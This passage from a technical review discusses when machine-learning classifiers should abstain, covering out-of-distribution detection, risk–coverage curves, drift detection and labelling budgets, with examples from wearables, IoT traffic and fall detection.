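|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.91 | 1.1% | 0.2% |

If a window is already close to ambiguous, even a slight sign of novelty is enough to make the system abstain. A fixed threshold on the novelty score alone can't reproduce this behavior.

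Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best possible policy adds the two risks in this way. Their version can be written as

(1 − p) + (L − c) × q/(1 − q) > c,

which is the same condition rearranged. (They also allow abstention to cost a different amount on unknown inputs.) The odds q/(1 − q) equal the odds of an unknown event before the measurement, multiplied by the density of unknown data at that input divided by the density of known data. This density ratio is also the score that gives the highest possible AUROC, so AUROC measures one of the two ingredients.

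Under this rule, choosing a threshold implies a value of L. In the earlier bell-curve example, 50 of every 10,000 windows were unknown. Suppose also that c = 0.1 and every known window has p = 0.95. If L = 5, the best threshold on the novelty score is 1.35, which flags 8.8% of known windows and 74% of unknown ones. If L = 1, the best threshold rises to 2.20, which flags 1.4% of known windows and 42% of unknown ones. The usual 5% false-alarm rate is best only if L is about 2.8.

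A developer can rarely calculate q, because that requires knowing how common unknown events are and what they look like. The rule is still useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold. If unknown events become more common, or mislabeling them has worse consequences, the threshold should be lower.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form, with Chow's rule as the special case in which unknown events carry no penalty. They also prove that a threshold on softmax confidence can't replace it in general. Suppose a window has a 90% chance of being unknown, a 9.5% chance of being cycling and a 0.5% chance of being walking. A perfectly calibrated softmax over the known classes still gives cycling 95%, the same as it would if unknown events were ruled out. For developers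 without examples of unknown events, they propose combining an existing confidence score with an existing novelty score.

### Selective classification

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may abstain. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives its two standard measures. Coverage is the share of inputs the system labels, and selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the system labels more inputs.

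Suppose a system labels five windows. From the most confident label to the least, the labels are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |

The average risk, 0.197, is the area under the curve, and lower is better. A perfect score would rank both wrong labels last, giving an area of 0.13. To compare scores across classifiers with different accuracy, Heng and Soh use a normalized area, here (0.197 − 0.13)/(0.40 − 0.13), or 0.25. On this scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is about what abstaining at random would give.

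The curve is useful when nobody can weigh a wrong label against an abstention on the same scale. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two alternatives to setting penalties for each: fix the coverage and minimise the risk, or fix the risk and maximise the coverage. A shore station whose staff can check 30 ships a day would fix the coverage. A clinic that can tolerate 2% wrong labels would fix the risk, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) works out the best policy for that case.

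Unknown events need a limit of their own. In an example with synthetic data, Franc and colleagues required each method to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones, then compared the error on the known inputs that it accepted:

| Method | AUROC | OSCR area | Error on accepted known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| C | 0.76 | 0.86 | Could not meet the limits |
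| D, two scores combined | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.3% |

Among the three methods with a single score, A has the highest AUROC and C has the highest OSCR, but B is the best choice under these limits. Method D combines a score for likely mistakes with a score for novelty, and its weights can change with the limits. D was bound to do well on synthetic data, where both scores can be exact. With real sensors, both scores are estimates, and a poor novelty score could make D worse than confidence alone.

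Heng and Soh tested combined scores on images whose appearance had changed while the classes stayed the same. Their method measures how close an input's features are to those of training examples the classifier labelled correctly and to those of examples it mislabelled, then adds the gap between the two highest logits. On one network, the normalized area averaged over four test sets was 0.157 for the best combination, 0.172 for the logit gap alone, 0.264 for softmax confidence and 0.573 for energy. Most of the improvement over softmax came from the logit gap, which needs no stored data. On written product reviews from new sources, the improvement over softmax was much smaller, with 0.387 for the best combination and 0.401 for softmax.

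The method needs training examples that the classifier mislabels, and an accurate classifier mislabels few. When Heng and Soh tested another network with only 1% of the labelled images, the unnormalized area rose from 0.041 to 0.105 for a version based on class averages, but only from 0.040 to 0.046 for one based on nearest neighbours. A sensor developer with a small dataset should therefore prefer the nearest-neighbour version.

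*Certify or Refuse* (2026) aims to certify limits on risk and coverage after conditions change. It assumes that each input is as likely to get a wrong label as before, and that no kind of input becomes more than B times as common. Both assumptions are doubtful for a wearable sensor. If some windows that look like cycling now come from rowing, the same input is more likely to get a wrong label. Moving a watch to the other wrist can produce readings that never occurred in the original data, so no finite B is large enough.

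### When flagging a familiar input is right

In an open-set test, every flag on a known class is a false alarm, even if the classifier would have mislabelled the input. Suppose a test has 100 unknown inputs, 100 fresh known inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and 100 drifted known inputs of which it mislabels 60, about the same share as for the warmed-up Bluetooth devices. Any wrong label costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.1. Two ideal detectors give a score of 1 to the inputs they flag and 0 to the rest:

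| Detector | Inputs flagged | AUROC for unknown events | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect at finding unknown events | 100 | 1.00 | 70 |
| Perfect at finding wrong labels | 160 | 0.85 | 16 |

The detector with the perfect AUROC costs more than four times as much, because it lets through all 60 wrong labels on drifted inputs.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for judging monitors by the errors they catch. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images for two networks and 27 test sets. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also mislabels ordinary images of known classes. It did worse on images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, where it also rejected many that the network labelled correctly.

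Their brightness example shows why "unfamiliar" is hard to define under drift. As they brightened the images in steps, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which the images stopped being familiar. Comparing the penalties for abstaining and for mislabeling gives a clearer rule. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.3 and the system can't tell which labels are correct within a step, it should label the images at the step with 80% accuracy and abstain at the step with 55%.

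*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. A developer can apply this standard with little extra work when fitting a monitor. When Guérin and colleagues removed the mislabelled training examples before fitting one simple monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% with no loss of precision. A similar step helped much more in the Wi-Fi fingerprinting study, which fitted OpenMax only to confident, correctly labelled examples.

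AUROC for unknown events still matters when the operator wants to know whether an event is unknown. For example, a shore station needs to know when an unlisted ship is present. A monitor that also flags listed ships with drifting transmitters would keep wrong names out of the log, but the station would then send its patrol boat to listed ships.

### When abstention makes a monitor useless

A system can avoid every wrong label by always abstaining. *Certify or Refuse* therefore defines the risk of a policy with zero coverage as infinite, so that nobody can certify it. Guérin and colleagues describe the loss from abstaining in terms of availability, a system's readiness to deliver correct service. Availability falls whenever a monitor rejects a valid answer.

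A rule that looks reasonable can make a system abstain on every input. In the electronic-nose study, Siwek and colleagues accepted a label without further checks only if three classifiers agreed and each was at least 90% confident. When they trained the classifiers on about 3% of the available data, this rule accepted no labels in all five test runs. With the limit at 80%, it accepted none in two runs, almost all in another and a moderate share in the other two. The accepted labels were nearly always right, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would have missed the problem.

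A detector can also flag too much to be useful. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, studied a classifier that recognises 21 types of internet-connected device, such as speakers and cameras, from records of their network connections. Their drift detector flags a record if any of 22 features falls outside its usual range for the predicted device. Over two years without updates, it flagged 77% of the records the classifier mislabelled, but also 51% of those the classifier labelled correctly.

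The detector was designed to guide retraining, not to withhold labels. If it were used for abstention, with a penalty of 0.1 for each withheld label and 1 for each wrong label accepted, it would reduce the total penalty by 0.9 for each wrong label it withheld and increase it by 0.1 for each correct one. Accepting every label would be better unless the classifier mislabelled more than about 7% of records.

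### Waiting, measuring again and asking

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists three options for a withheld case: sending it to a human expert, sending it to a more powerful model, or collecting more data. A more powerful model may resolve an ambiguous input, but if it has the same list of classes as the original model, it also lacks a label for an unknown activity such as rowing.

A system can often collect more data just by waiting. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) describes a system by Suutala and Röning that recognises people by their footsteps. It combines several classifiers' results for each footstep, then combines several footsteps before deciding whether to reject. The extra footsteps help because a flaw in one footstep affects every classifier that uses it. Combining 50 messages helped the shore station on the Istanbul Strait in the same way. Waiting suits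 rowing, which goes on for minutes, better than a fall, which is over in a second or two.

The system can also query another sensor. A watch could leave its air-pressure sensor off to save power and switch it on only when the motion data fit both standing and an elevator ride. This works for an ambiguity the developers foresaw, but they can't choose the right extra sensor for every unexpected event.

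A person can name an activity that is not on the system's list. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* cites two robot systems, KnowNo and Act or Ask, that use uncertainty to decide when to request help or defer a decision. The number of questions soon becomes a problem on a watch, which would ask its wearer 36 an hour at a 5% abstention rate. Grouping neighbouring windows would reduce this number, but the tenth question of the day still annoys the wearer more than the first. This means that c rises with use, and a threshold that was right for occasional questions becomes too low.

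### Twenty flagged samples become a class

If nobody is available to answer, the system can store the input. Siwek and colleagues tested a quarantine cycle on their root-pathogen data. The system put a reading in a buffer if both their Mahalanobis score and a small second network flagged it. When the buffer held 20 readings, the system treated them as a new class and retrained its classifiers on the original training data plus those 20.

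The buffer filled in 19 of 25 simulations. In those 19, the retrained system recognised 98.2% of held-out readings from the new pathogen. If the other six simulations, which produced no new class, count as zero, the average is about 75%. Accuracy on the old classes rose from 98.7% to 99.3%, but this is weak evidence that the system forgot nothing, because the same readings had already been used to set the thresholds.

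The six failures are more serious than the average detection rate of 66.8% suggests. Each simulation contained 264 readings of the new pathogen, so when the buffer never reached 20, the two tests together had caught fewer than 8% of them. All six occurred in two of the five data splits, and the records don't show why.

The simulations were also favourable because about 44% of the readings in each stream came from the new pathogen. With a detection rate of 66.8% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, nearly every reading in the buffer should come from that pathogen. If only 50 of 10,000 readings were new, the same rates would give about 33 correct detections and 80 false alarms. A buffer of 20 would then hold about six readings of the new odour and 14 of familiar ones, and the system would learn a spurious class from this mixture.

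Two new odours arriving together would also end up in one class, because the simulated buffer accepted every flagged reading without checking whether the readings were similar. Siwek and colleagues suggest showing quarantined samples to an expert and testing a new class before release, but tried neither. With 20 samples to look at, an expert check would be a small burden compared with the damage from a false class.

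### Thirty-three labels a week

For devices already on the list, human labels mainly help the classifier keep up with drift. Azizi and colleagues trained their classifier on traffic from the last three months of 2021 and tracked its performance through 2022 and 2023. Labelling all the new traffic and retraining every week almost eliminated the decline, but required about 33,000 labels a week. They then limited labelling to 0.1% of the new traffic, or about 33 labels a week.

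Their main finding is that a drift detector is more useful for deciding how much to label than for deciding what to label. Each week they divided the share of traffic that the detector flagged by the highest weekly share so far, and used that fraction of the labelling budget on samples chosen at random from all the traffic. If the detector flagged 30% this week and the previous high was 40%, they used three quarters of the budget.

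| What people labelled | Share of traffic labelled | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random records, full budget every week | 0.100% | 0.897 |
| Random records, amount follows the flagged share | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| Random records, amount follows the number of low-confidence records | 0.087% | 0.894 |
| Random records, amount varies at random | 0.050% | 0.880 |
| The least confident records | 0.100% | 0.885 |

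The first and last rows use the same number of labels, so comparing them is a fair test of how to choose records, and random choice does slightly better. In an earlier test without the budget, labelling only flagged records gave a macro-F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.965 for random records. That comparison is less fair because the random strategy used almost four times as many labels.

Results from one device suggest that flagged records make poor training data because they miss some of the device's new behaviour. In the week from 30 July 2022, the F1 score for a Google smart speaker fell from 0.94 to 0.45. Retraining on the flagged records didn't help, and the score was 0.39 a week later. The flagged records covered less of the speaker's new behaviour than a random sample did.

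The evidence that the amount should follow the drift is weaker. Azizi and colleagues did not test a constant rate of 0.083%. A straight line between the results at 0.050% and 0.100% gives about 0.891 at that rate, and the difference between this and the adaptive result of 0.893 is well within the variation between repeated runs. The detector may still be worth having because, unlike a low confidence score, it identifies which features have changed.

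All the traffic in this study came from the 21 known device types. A random sample of 33 records would probably miss a rare new device. An operator who faces both drift and new devices could divide the sample between random records, to follow drift, and the most unusual records, to look for new device types. No result here shows the best split.

### When the reference is out of date

The OpenCSI presence detector can abstain because its radio links are unreliable, even when nothing in the input is unusual. Khamaisi and colleagues define calibration maturity as a weighted average of the links' reliability scores and recommend that the system abstain when it falls below about 0.65. Each link's score is the product of four factors between 0 and 1, so modest declines in all four can trigger abstention. For example, if all four factors are 0.89 on every link, calibration maturity is about 0.63.

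They report that when they tested the system with another room's reference, maturity dropped below the limit within seconds, so the system could have abstained instead of giving wrong answers. Fifteen seconds of fresh empty-room data restored F1 to 0.976, almost as good as the result with the thirty seconds mentioned earlier.

The maturity limit needs more testing. After five minutes of normal warm-up, maturity was 0.67, 0.65 and 0.62 in the three test rooms, so a strict limit of 0.65 would have kept the system abstaining in the third room even though nothing was wrong. A maturity limit, whatever its value, also wouldn't detect a reference that is recent but wrong.

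### What a rising abstention rate means

If a watch normally withholds 5% of its labels and starts to withhold 10%, something has changed, and an operator can notice this without labeling any new data. With 1,000 independent inputs, a 5% rate gives an average of 50 abstentions with a standard deviation of about seven, so 80 would be a clear signal. Windows from one wearer are not independent, so it is safer to compare each day's abstention rate with the same person's earlier days.

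In the network-traffic study, a detector that was not updated flagged an average of 29% of correctly labelled records in the first six months. The share kept growing, and the average over two years was 51%. The devices were behaving in new ways that did not yet cause wrong labels, so the rise in flags was an early sign of drift but a poor measure of how many labels were wrong.

A higher rate can also mean that unknown events have become more common, and telling the two causes apart requires the extra information discussed earlier, such as a reference signal or a few labels. A low rate does not rule out a problem. When Azizi and colleagues retrained the detector on the records it had flagged, it flagged fewer and fewer records, while much of the new behaviour remained unlabelled. A threshold that adjusts itself makes the rate useless as a warning, as in the cracked bearing example.

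### When silence is dangerous

Abstention is safe only if what happens next is safe. For example, a watch may be designed to call for help after a fall. A fall from a ladder may look unlike any fall in the training data and get a high novelty score. If the watch discards novel inputs, it won't call for help when the wearer needs it.

Suppose we score the harm of a missed fall at 100, an unnecessary emergency call at 1, and asking the wearer "Are you all right?" at 0.1. If a window has a 2% chance of being a fall, the average harm is 2 for doing nothing, 0.98 for calling and 0.1 for asking. Asking is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of a fall is above 0.1%. But this holds only if the watch calls for help when nobody answers. If it treats no answer as "all right", an unconscious wearer gets no help, and asking is hardly better than doing nothing.

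The rule of Franc and colleagues assigns the same abstention penalty to every known class, which doesn't suit a fall detector because withholding "walking" does almost no harm, while withholding "fall" may lead to a death. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes a branch of the field in which developers set a separate penalty for each class. The expected penalty for abstaining would then be the sum of each known class's penalty multiplied by its probability, plus a term for unknown events.

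The default action after abstention needs as much thought as the threshold. If OpenCSI controls ventilation, the fans can run as if someone were in the room until the reference is reliable again, though this uses some extra electricity. Apple's Crash Detection calls for help if the user doesn't respond, which can save an unconscious driver but also led to false calls from ski areas. A louder alarm or stronger vibration might have prevented some of those calls without changing the classifier.
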